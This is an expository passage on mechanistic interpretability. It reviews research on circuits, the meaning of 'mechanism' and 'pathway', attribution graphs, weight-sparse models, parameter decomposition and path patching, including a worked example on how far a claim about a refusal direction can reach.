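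Later tests were less favourable. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) examined six circuits from the literature and found that those researchers had hard-coded into a model fitted the ideal. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary, and that the indirect-object circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs.

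### Two hundred neurons for "is" or "are"

The best current evidence for causal sparsity comes from a simpler task in a much larger model. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent" and measured its preference for the plural or singular verb. They scored each MLP neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two versions by an estimate of how much the verb preference changes per unit of activation. The estimate came from a copy of the model with linear approximations in place of its nonlinear steps. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons and ablated the rest in the original model.

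About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb. About 200, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's MLP neurons, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits built from the entries of the MLPs' output vectors instead of neurons were about 100 times larger.

This is compatible with inneratom-ai's finding that a large model needs up to 286,000 neurons for a single token. That figure is for predicting the next word about as well as usual, whereas Arora and colleagues studied what a model needs to choose between two forms of one verb. A neuron that makes the model expect a verb at all raises the scores of both forms equally, so it doesn't count towards that choice. Attention heads were also not candidates for ablation.

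The connections are less sparse than the neurons. Recovering just over 80% of the behaviour took about 100,000 connections, or edges, among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. That is an average of 100 edges per neuron, far too many for an engineer to recognise the result as a circuit diagram.

### Attribution graphs

Many circuits built from features, including the best-known ones from a commercial model, come from a method that Anthropic published in March 2025. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first built a replacement model, a copy of the original in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts,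 which excluded the easiest cases, where the original was more than 80% confident.

The team then corrected the replacement for each prompt by copying the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run, holding them fixed, and adding error terms to make up for whatever the transcoder got wrong. If an MLP adds 5 along some direction and the features predict 3, the error term adds the missing 2. The corrected model always gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

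With attention held fixed, features affect one another in a simple way. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of *s* on this prompt and w(s→t) is the virtual weight between them. Adding up all the edges into *t* gives its total input. The complete graph can have millions of edges, so the team removes the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. What remains often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which researchers then group by hand into a diagram with a few boxes.

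Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. The graph suggested that the model reaches this answer through features for Texas and also through a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The team tested this in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital mostly unchanged. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento.

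Arora and colleagues later found similar steps in a different model using neurons instead of transcoder features. Their method picked out 257 neurons for the Dallas question, and they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues found. Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the top answer as expected. This agreement makes it less likely that the steps come only from the transcoder, although both diagrams leave out most of the parts the methods found.

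The successes are also a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Nobody can interpret the error terms. Because attention is held fixed, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended there. For these reasons, the team treats a graph as a hypothesis to test in the original model.

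### Interference weights

An attribution graph describes one prompt, unlike a radio's wiring diagram, which applies whatever station the radio is tuned to. Virtual weights stay the same for every input, which makes them a natural place to look for a general diagram, but some are large even though the connection is useless or harmful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that their team studied single prompts mainly to avoid this problem.

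Turner and colleagues found such weights in a small one-layer language model trained on ordinary text and code. After the letters "IN" in ACETYLCHOLINE, the model correctly predicts "E". Yet the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model counteract this prediction enough that it has little effect.

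Training produces such connections because it can't set each one separately. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so it has about 16.8 million direct connections from input to output tokens. All of them pass through a residual stream with 256 dimensions, and the two matrices on either side of it contain only 2.1 million numbers in total. Adjusting one connection therefore changes others. Electrical circuits have a similar problem called crosstalk, where a signal in one wire leaks into its neighbour, but engineers can usually reduce it by moving the wires apart.

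Turner and colleagues wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, about 331 million. They then measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much worse the predictions become without it. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01, which corresponds to giving the correct token about 1% less probability on average.

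Many weights can be removed, but nearly 100 million remain, in a model that originally had 2.9 million parameters. A looser standard would leave fewer. The team estimates that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total help, but reaching 99% takes 13.6%. With the current features, a person could not read a wiring diagram of even this tiny model. The team suspects that better units would give a sparser description.

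### Different circuits for the same task

If a circuit were a part of the model that existed independently of the search for it, repeated searches should find the same one. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and has to produce D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control with a natural mixture. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

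Their search method, ACDC, starts with the whole graph and repeatedly cuts edges whose removal has little effect on the output. The circuits it found for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and clearly different from them. A reader could easily have concluded that the model copies rare tokens by a different mechanism.

The team then tested each circuit on the other bands. Edges that ACDC had found for only one band also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges common to most bands were enough to reach at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on the same band returned different edges. The team concludes that ACDC samples from many subgraphs that work equally well. A smaller experiment with subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

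To check that the tests were strong enough to detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different groups of components. The same tests detected that difference. However, they did not measure specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a component, so rare and common tokens could still differ there.

The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide much of this. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. On a shared bus, that gives every later component access to the signal. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the selected edges, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points lower. A high score for the components alone doesn't test the arrows in a circuit diagram, so researchers who draw particular arrows should test those too.

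### Enough is not everything

"These 200 neurons are enough to control the verb" is a claim about what happens when all the other neurons are ablated together:

F(C) ≈ F(M)

"The other neurons do nothing" is a much stronger claim. It requires that ablating any set *S* of parts outside the circuit leaves the score alone:

F(M∖S) ≈ F(M) for every S outside C

Suppose one neuron outside the circuit adds 5 to the score and another subtracts 5. Ablating both leaves the score unchanged, so the circuit appears to explain the whole behaviour. Ablating only one moves the score by 5. An engineer who used the circuit diagram to predict the effect of a small edit elsewhere in the model could therefore be wrong.

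Ablating a circuit also doesn't show that the neurons outside it are idle. Arora and colleagues found that the verb preference nearly disappeared without the 200 neurons in their circuit, so the preference depends on those neurons, but it may depend on others too. Even if the other neurons were idle for this choice, they could matter for another choice in the same sentence, or for the same choice in a sentence unlike the ones tested.

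### Training a model to have circuits

Researchers at OpenAI tried to build a model closer to what the word "circuit" suggests. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), they trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes this as a simple way to ensure that interactions are sparse and free of interference weights.

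The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performed well when all the other nodes were held at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Ablating a circuit's few nodes badly damaged performance on its task.

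The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The two neurons and the two attention channels that use them have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit, which makes this circuit much more like an amplifier on a board than anything in Llama is.

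The circuits for other tasks were messier. One that counts nested brackets uses six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team thinks it would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance. Some nodes still take part in several tasks.

For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team has not been able to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, partly because current hardware is much better at dense calculations. The team doesn't expect to train a frontier model this way.

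Another problem is that the team's search method can find a circuit even for a nonsense task, which a reliable method shouldn't do. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on children's stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task in which a sentence about Rita must end in "when" and one about Leo must end in "is". It found a circuit with over 95% accuracy and only about 30 nodes. The circuit for the real task of choosing "she" or "he" was smaller, with about 10 nodes.

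Some parts also behaved differently once the rest of the model was ablated. One node responded to male names in the intact model and to female names in the circuit. A node's activation depends on everything that feeds into it, whereas a resistor keeps the same resistance when its neighbours are removed.

The circuits could fail on new inputs as well. In one task the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and the search used only sentences in which the two people had different genders. Many of the circuits picked the opposite of the second person's gender. They failed when both people had the same gender, whereas the original model was right 81% of the time.

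A commenter on Drori's post suggests that these circuits work because the search can choose ablations whose effects cancel, as in the two-neuron example. The proposed remedy is to let an opponent choose which discarded parts to ablate, to try to make the circuit fail. Drori's results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse training. The problem may also be smaller in the original study, because Gao and colleagues replaced ablated nodes with averages, while Drori set them to zero to get smaller circuits.

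It is still uncertain whether the findings transfer to ordinary models. Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which sharply raised that model's probability of producing a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. The results show that the two models share some information in a form the bridges can translate, but the ordinary model could still spread the computation over many more parts.

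The bracket-counting circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake. When tested, the full sparse model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The ordinary models may well use some kind of average too, but we can't tell from the shared mistake how many parts compute the average or whether those parts also do other jobs.

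## Mechanism

A circuit diagram shows which parts of a network affect one another. "Mechanism" suggests an explanation of how those parts produce a behaviour, and "the mechanism" suggests that there is exactly one. Interpretability researchers have good ways of showing that a part contributes to a behaviour. Showing that only one explanation fits the evidence is much harder, and in networks small enough to check thoroughly, there are usually many explanations that fit.

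### Parts that do something

In 2000 the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include transmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities include releasing and binding. The organisation matters too, because the parts of a clock can't tell the time until they are assembled.

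Williams and colleagues suggest that this technical sense is what makes mechanistic interpretability mechanistic. In a transformer, the entities might be attention heads, and the activities might be detecting a repeated name or copying a name. The organisation would be the order of the layers and the directions along which later heads read what earlier ones wrote. The definition doesn't require the parts to be few or close together, and it omits Woodward's condition that each part can be changed separately.

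Craver later proposed that a part belongs to a mechanism if someone can change the behaviour of the whole by changing the part, and can also change the part by changing what the whole is doing. The hippocampus passes this test for memory, because damage to it impairs memory and giving someone a memory task changes its activity. A radio's plug doesn't pass, because unplugging it stops the music but switching from music to news does nothing to the plug. The sound of a heartbeat doesn't pass either, because it changes when the heart pumps faster but muffling it doesn't affect the pumping.

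### Testing one attention head

A name mover in GPT-2 Small is an attention head that copies the correct name, "Mary", to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

A researcher can test whether the head affects the behaviour by ablating it and measuring how far the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" falls. A large drop is evidence that the head contributes, but a small drop may only mean that later layers have compensated. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add that the amount of compensation varies with the input, and they draw a comparison with a song region in the brains of zebra finches. Suddenly silencing that region disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to it. In the model, patching only the head's direct route to the output avoids much of the compensation,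 since the inputs to later heads don't change.

To see whether changing the task changes what the head does, the researcher can make Mary the repeated name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", so a name mover should shift its attention from Mary to John. Every head reads from the shared residual stream, so almost any edit to the sentence will slightly change almost every head's output. The researcher therefore needs to predict a particular change and compare it with what other heads do.

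Even a head that passes both tests may not do what the researcher thinks. Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role. If ablating a head lowers the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", the head might be promoting "Mary" or suppressing "John". Forcing the head to attend to "John" would help to tell which, because a head that copies names should make "John" more likely and one that suppresses names should make it less likely.

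Some philosophers object that one can change a whole only by changing its parts, so the whole's influence on a part can't be causal. This objection matters less for a network if "changing the task" means changing the input, which affects both the head and the answer. The experiment then shows that the head responds to the task, which is what researchers need to know.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

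The field doesn't hold itself to Craver's test, or to any single standard. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that researchers use "mechanistic interpretability" for four things:

1. Research that explains a network through causal mechanisms in its intermediate representations (the narrow technical use).
2. Any research that describes a model's internals (the broad technical use).
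3. Research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community, which has close ties to AI safety (the narrow cultural use).
4. Any research on interpreting AI, especially language models (the broad cultural use).

One example of a causal mechanism is the induction head. After "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because some heads find an earlier "A" and others attend to the token that followed it. Some researchers want a narrower definition that requires a complete causal account from input to output. Induction heads alone would not count as a mechanism under that definition, because the account would also have to include how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns what the heads find into a prediction.

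Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read from a model's activations whether a noun is singular or plural. This work is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one, because the researcher hasn't intervened on the model. Whether it is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense depends on who trained the probe, since Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers into communities by their lead authors' backgrounds and professional networks.

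Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" while working on image classifiers, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. When researchers who adopted the term turned to language models, an older community was already studying neurons, attention and probes in them, and had held its own workshop since 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from that community, argue that the newcomers often reinvented its methods and repeated its debates. They add that funding and social pressure now encourage the older community to adopt the newcomers' label. Because the label can indicate a researcher's community rather than their method, a reader can't assume that a "mechanistic" result includes causal evidence.

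### The same complaint in neuroscience

"Mechanism" is ambiguous in neuroscience too. In *Causation in neuroscience*, Ross and Bassett (2024) distinguish three uses. The narrow use covers small-scale physical causes described in detail, such as the opening of an ion channel. The broad use covers nearly any causal system, including "network mechanisms" that span the brain. The non-causal use covers things such as brain activity that merely accompanies a conscious experience.

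Mixing these uses can cause practical problems. Reviewers and authors argue over whether a paper offers "mechanistic insight" while meaning different things by the phrase. The US National Institute of Mental Health accepts only "mechanistic" clinical trials under several of its funding schemes, but the official definition of such a trial itself contains the phrase "mechanism of action". Ross and Bassett also worry that "mechanism" has become a status word, which tempts scientists to stretch it. Readers may then believe that researchers have found a small-scale physical cause, or any cause at all, when they haven't.

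Ross and Bassett reject keeping all three meanings of "mechanism" because the meanings conflict. They advise scientists to say which meaning they intend and, preferably, to use the word only in the narrow sense. Large-scale causal systems would still be good explanations under other names, such as pathway, cascade or circuit.

Ross and Bassett (2024) note in *Reply to ‘Causal prominence for neuroscience’* that Tseng and Cheng, in a published response, largely agreed about the problems. Tseng and Cheng proposed "causal prominence", which combines causation with the statistical idea of effect size. A large-scale system could then be called a "mechanism" if it had a large enough effect on the phenomenon.

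Part of Ross and Bassett's advice carries over to AI. A direction that only correlates with a behaviour is not a mechanism for it, and calling it one will mislead people. The restriction to small-scale parts is less helpful, because a researcher can change a direction across thousands of neurons in a transformer as precisely as a single neuron. In a brain, controlling a pattern across thousands of cells is much harder than silencing one region. Effect size is also easy to measure in a network, but it can't be the only criterion, because unplugging a radio stops the music even though the plug doesn't explain how the radio produces it.

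### 45,543 explanations of one small network

Researchers often write that they have discovered "the circuit" or "the mechanism" for a task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the field's own standards, using networks small enough to list the candidate explanations.

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The team trained it on zeros and ones with a little random noise, then searched for explanations in two ways.

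One way was to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. The team took every possible subgraph, deleted the rest of the network and checked whether what remained still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations, or 45,543 in total.

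One neuron can have several readings. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one input is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if a researcher counts any activation above 0.25 as "on", and an AND gate if the cut-off is 0.75. Both readings remain possible if the researcher can also find consistent readings for the later neurons.

The other way was to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". For each algorithm, the team tried to match the intermediate steps to groups of neurons. It tested each match with activation patching, checking whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. The test found 159 perfect matches across the two algorithms, with at least one for each, so it did not settle which algorithm the network used or where the steps took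 place.

The team repeated the searches on many networks with different random starting weights:

| Hidden layer size | Median number of interpretations, starting from circuits | Median number of matches, starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons | 38 | 8 |
| 5 neurons | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but there was no significant further change beyond four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

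The huge numbers somewhat overstate the disagreement. If a circuit works, the same circuit with one idle neuron added usually works too, and the count includes both. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove many of these duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity still didn't single out one explanation. The networks are also tiny, and a task with only four distinct inputs rules out few explanations. A language model's behaviour on thousands of varied prompts should rule out more, although a larger network also contains more candidates.

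Recent work suggests that the problem doesn't disappear in larger models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. There are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose a circuit of 100 edges from 1,000, so many choices will have nearly the same effect on the output. If the right answer scores clearly higher than the others, small differences between those effects won't change the model's answer. The proof doesn't show how often researchers will encounter these alternative circuits.

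*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) provides some evidence on whether a circuit is unique. The researchers took language models from three families, found the group of neurons that a study would normally report for a question, and tested every subset of the group. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. So the phrase "the circuit" may be more accurate for some prompts than for others, even within one model.

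A behavior can also have several explanations because the network produces it in several ways. In a review of earlier work, Bayat Makou and colleagues mention parallel routes in Llama-2 7B that all write the answer at the same time. A researcher who finds one of these routes has found a real part of the process but missed the others. If two readings of the same neurons are incompatible, however, at least one may describe steps that never happen.

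A mechanism found in one network need not be present in another that behaves identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, that all learned to report with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. In each network, the researchers copied units' activations from one run into another and looked for the smallest set of units that reliably carried the answer over. This set had two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

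### One true decomposition

Williams and colleagues think there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the truly mechanistic one. One scientist may treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity, while another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Which level matters most depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling an output or understanding how a model generalises. On this view, which philosophers call explanatory pluralism, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, not by whether it mirrors the network's "real" structure.

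Pluralism is convincing when explanations describe different levels. An account of GPT-2 in terms of heads and one in terms of neurons can both be true, just as a subway map and a street map can both be accurate. But pluralism doesn't fully account for Méloux and colleagues' result, because they deliberately kept the purpose and the level of description fixed. The explanations they found contradict each other about which logical steps the same network performs.

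Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi were more optimistic in 2025, arguing that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. It follows, they say, that there is a fact about how well a proposed explanation fits a model. They want explanations in mechanistic interpretability to be causal and falsifiable, and to describe things that are really in the network instead of useful fictions. They acknowledge that the field's success depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

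The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because the weights can make most explanations wrong and still leave several that are right. The word "extract", however, suggests that each explanation already exists in the network as a separate object. The XOR results don't rule that out, but they show that researchers can't use the usual tests to distinguish such an explanation from thousands of others that also pass. Either the tests need to be stricter, or researchers should expect to report several explanations and say what they have in common.

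### Looking for mechanisms in the weights

Parameter decomposition is one attempt to make the tests stricter. Sparse autoencoders divide a network's activations into features, and researchers must then work out how the network computes with them. Parameter decomposition instead divides up the weights, which determine how the network computes, and treats the pieces as candidate mechanisms.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the approach. They imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons across several layers. All the weights involved still make up one pattern, which is a single vector in the space of all the network's weights. On inputs that don't use the fact, someone could delete that pattern without changing the output. The method looks for patterns that meet three conditions:

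- **Faithfulness:** the patterns add up to the network's actual weights. (For circuits, the same word means reproducing the model's behaviour, which is a weaker demand.)
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each one uses as little machinery as possible.

Braun and colleagues argue that we can justifiably say a decomposition has identified the network's mechanisms if it meets these conditions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) repeats this definition for a more scalable version of the method. The team tested the original method on three toy models whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms with only small errors.

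The faithfulness condition assumes that mechanisms combine by addition. The same weights can be written as a sum in endless ways, so the choice of patterns depends largely on the minimality condition, which assumes that the network uses different parts on different inputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) takes this for granted and calls such networks modular, though the property is closer to causal sparsity. If an important mechanism is active on every input, minimality gives no reason to separate it from anything else that is always active.

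Simplicity assumes that researchers can measure how complicated a mechanism is. Bushnaq and colleagues build theirs from the simplest kind of matrix, which reads along one direction *v* and writes along another, *u*. For an input *x*, its contribution is

(v · x) u

This is zero when *x* is at right angles to *v*. Even pieces this simple sometimes had two unrelated functions, one when v · x was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative, like the two poles of a neuron. The team added a penalty to discourage this, but says a principled measure of simplicity is still missing.

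Bushnaq and colleagues also added a condition to rule out the cancelling effects that can make circuit tests misleading. Removing any combination of unneeded pieces, fully or partly, must leave the output roughly unchanged. There are too many combinations to try them all, so during training an optimiser searches for the ones that change the output most.

The method produced about 10,000 active pieces from a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. Many pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads, so a single head may be the wrong part to apply Craver's test to. Editing one piece by hand also changed the model's predictions of emoticons as intended, which is the kind of control a mechanistic explanation should make possible.

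The model did worse with only the needed pieces. Its loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the original had reached after a tenth of its training. The pieces that the method marked as unneeded weren't always safe to remove, either. Searching for a harmful combination changed the model's predictions moderately with 20 search steps and drastically with 160. The team argues that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessary, because some combinations would almost never matter in practice, but it expects that a better decomposition could be much more resistant.

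These results are promising for a first attempt on a whole language model. They don't yet show that the pieces are the model's own mechanisms, because training optimises the pieces to meet the conditions that define a mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models. A sum of pieces also isn't a complete mechanism in the philosophers' sense, because it doesn't show how the pieces interact, which the team had to trace separately.

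### A claim about refusal

Several 2026 papers examine how much researchers can conclude from an experiment. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) summarise the problem as "validation is not identification". A high faithfulness score shows that an explanation is consistent with a model's behaviour, but concluding that it is the right explanation also requires assumptions that rule out the others. In activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't switch on a route that is normally unused.

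Lin and Liu read ten well-known papers and found none with a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They also report finding no such section in 30 other papers, but this is much weaker evidence because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, and a section on assumptions would normally be in the body.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. They found that 47 to 54% of the claims could suggest more than the method supported, depending on how they treated conventional phrases. Language models did most of the coding, and the fact-checking against the original papers covered only 12 of the 50. The coding also treated "the circuit" as a claim that there is only one, when it may mean "the circuit we found".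 Joshi and colleagues therefore present the figure as a measure of how easily readers could be misled, not of how many findings are wrong.

One of their examples concerns refusal. Suppose a team finds a direction *v* in a model's activations *h* and adds a multiple of it:

h → h + αv

The model now refuses 90% of a set of harmless requests, up from 2%. The team announces that it has found the mechanism by which the model refuses. The experiment supports a smaller claim, which is that adding *v* at this layer makes the model refuse these requests more often. The announcement implies several other things, and each needs its own evidence:

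| What "the refusal mechanism" implies | What the team would need to show |
|---|---|
| The model uses *v* when it refuses without interference | *v* is strongly present in ordinary refusals, and removing it makes the model comply |
| Nothing else produces refusals | A search for other routes fails, including with *v* removed |
| *v* concerns refusal and not something mixed up with it | Changing *v* leaves related things, such as the tone of other answers, alone |
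| The result holds in general | The effect persists on new kinds of request, including new jailbreaks |

The first row is close to Craver's test. Adding *v* shows only that changing the part changes the whole. The team hasn't checked whether *v* changes when the model refuses without *v* being added.

Other explanations are a problem in practice. Lin and Liu describe an experiment by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, who patched what seemed to be the right direction for a known feature and saw the expected change in behaviour. They then activated a direction at right angles to it, within the same small subspace, and saw the same change. A team that stopped after the first patch would have had no reason to doubt its conclusion.

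Unlike a doctor, who can't find out what would have happened if a particular patient had not taken a drug, a researcher can run the same prompt again with *v* removed and everything before it unchanged. This shows whether removing *v* changes the model's response to that prompt, but not what would happen on another prompt, where the model might refuse without *v*.

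## Pathway

A researcher who knows which parts of a network influence which others, but not how, can describe a pathway without claiming to have found a mechanism. The word still suggests that influence follows a route and that blocking the route stops the influence. In language models, blocking the route often doesn't stop it, because later parts of the network can make up for much of what a researcher removes.

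### Routes without machinery

Ross (2018), in *Causal Concepts in Biology*, argues that biologists use "pathway" for something with four features. It is an ordered sequence of causal steps. Something flows along it, such as blood, energy or a signal. A description of it leaves out most of the causal detail. The description focuses on which steps lead to which, rather than on physical interactions such as pushing, binding or cutting. For example, the body makes the hormone deoxycorticosterone from cholesterol by way of pregnenolone and then progesterone, and it can't skip or reorder these steps. The usual diagram shows these chemicals but not the enzymes that convert them.

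Biologists often find a pathway before they know the mechanism. For example, they have mapped the stages by which stem cells become blood cells while describing the mechanisms as poorly understood. They find a mechanism by starting from a behaviour and taking the system apart, but they can find a pathway by adding a dye or a radioactive tracer and watching where it goes.

In *Explanation in Biology*, Ross argues against some philosophers' view that a pathway is an incompletely described mechanism, using the example of glycolysis, the ten-step process by which nearly all species break down glucose. The steps are the same across species but the enzymes can differ, so a biologist explaining what the species have in common has good reason to leave the enzymes out.

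Glennan (2025), in *On Mechanisms, Pathways, and their Models*, objects that being detailed is a property of descriptions, not of the things they describe. Protein synthesis, for example, is no more or less detailed than the circulation of the blood. He also thinks that "pathway" can mean either a standing network of routes, such as the blood vessels, or a journey, such as the conversion of cholesterol into a hormone. He counts a journey as a kind of mechanism because it is a process in which parts act in an organised way to produce something. He doesn't count a network of routes as one, because it does nothing by itself.

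This dispute matters less than its length suggests. Ross accepts that someone who prefers a broad notion of mechanism can call pathways a type of mechanism, as long as their distinctive features don't get lost. Glennan accepts that a pathway is sometimes a sufficient explanation. If someone asks how a patient caught a virus, the chain of contacts back to the first case is a good answer, but explaining why another person with the same contacts stayed healthy requires facts about the virus and the two people. Similarly, a pathway in a language model can show where the information behind an answer came from, but predicting what the model will do with an unfamiliar prompt usually requires more than the pathway.

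Glennan's distinction between roads and journeys is useful for transformers. The weights are like a road network because they determine which parts can influence which others. A run on one prompt is like a journey, and an attribution graph describes one such run. The graph leaves out routes that the model didn't use on that prompt but might use if a researcher blocked one that it did use.

### Path patching

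Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the path patching of Wang and colleagues to any set of routes through a network. Suppose a model has just two blocks, f₀ and f₁, and each adds its output to the residual stream. On input *x* the result is

G(x) = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

The input appears four times, once for each route to the output: straight through, through f₀ alone, through f₁ alone, and through f₀ and then f₁. Path patching lets a researcher change one appearance and leave the others as they were. To test the route through both blocks, the researcher uses a different input, *x′*, in that place only:

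G′ = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x′))

If the output barely changes, the difference in f₀'s output between the two inputs has little effect through f₁. Ordinary activation patching would have replaced f₀'s output in both places, so it couldn't have separated the route through both f₀ and f₁ from the one through f₀ alone.

The number of routes doubles with every block. GPT-2 Small has 24 blocks, so it has about 16.8 million routes, even if we treat all the heads in a layer as one part and ignore movement between positions. Researchers therefore propose a short list of routes, patch all the others, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

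Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for induction heads in a small two-layer model without MLPs. In the simplest account, the second-layer induction heads rely on one first-layer head that marks each token with the token before it. The routes in that account explained only 28% of the induction heads' effect on the model's predictions. Adding more routes, including some through heads that attend to several recent tokens, raised this to 73.5%. One of the induction heads also seemed to repeat words just because they had appeared before.

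Path patching can also help show what a route carries. In the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the signal that the detectors of the repeated name send to the four heads controlling the name movers. A replacement from a sentence with the name in a different position did at least 88% as much damage as patching the four heads themselves, while one from a sentence with a different name in the same position did less than 8% as much. The signal therefore mostly carries the repeated name's position rather than the name itself. This is about as close as interpretability comes to a tracer experiment, though nothing travels along the route, since each head writes a new vector.

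According to *The Same But Different* (2024), path patching has become the most standard technique in the field, but on its own it only identifies important heads. A result from path patching alone fits Ross's account of a pathway well, because it shows the connections and their order but not how each step works.

### Direct and total effects

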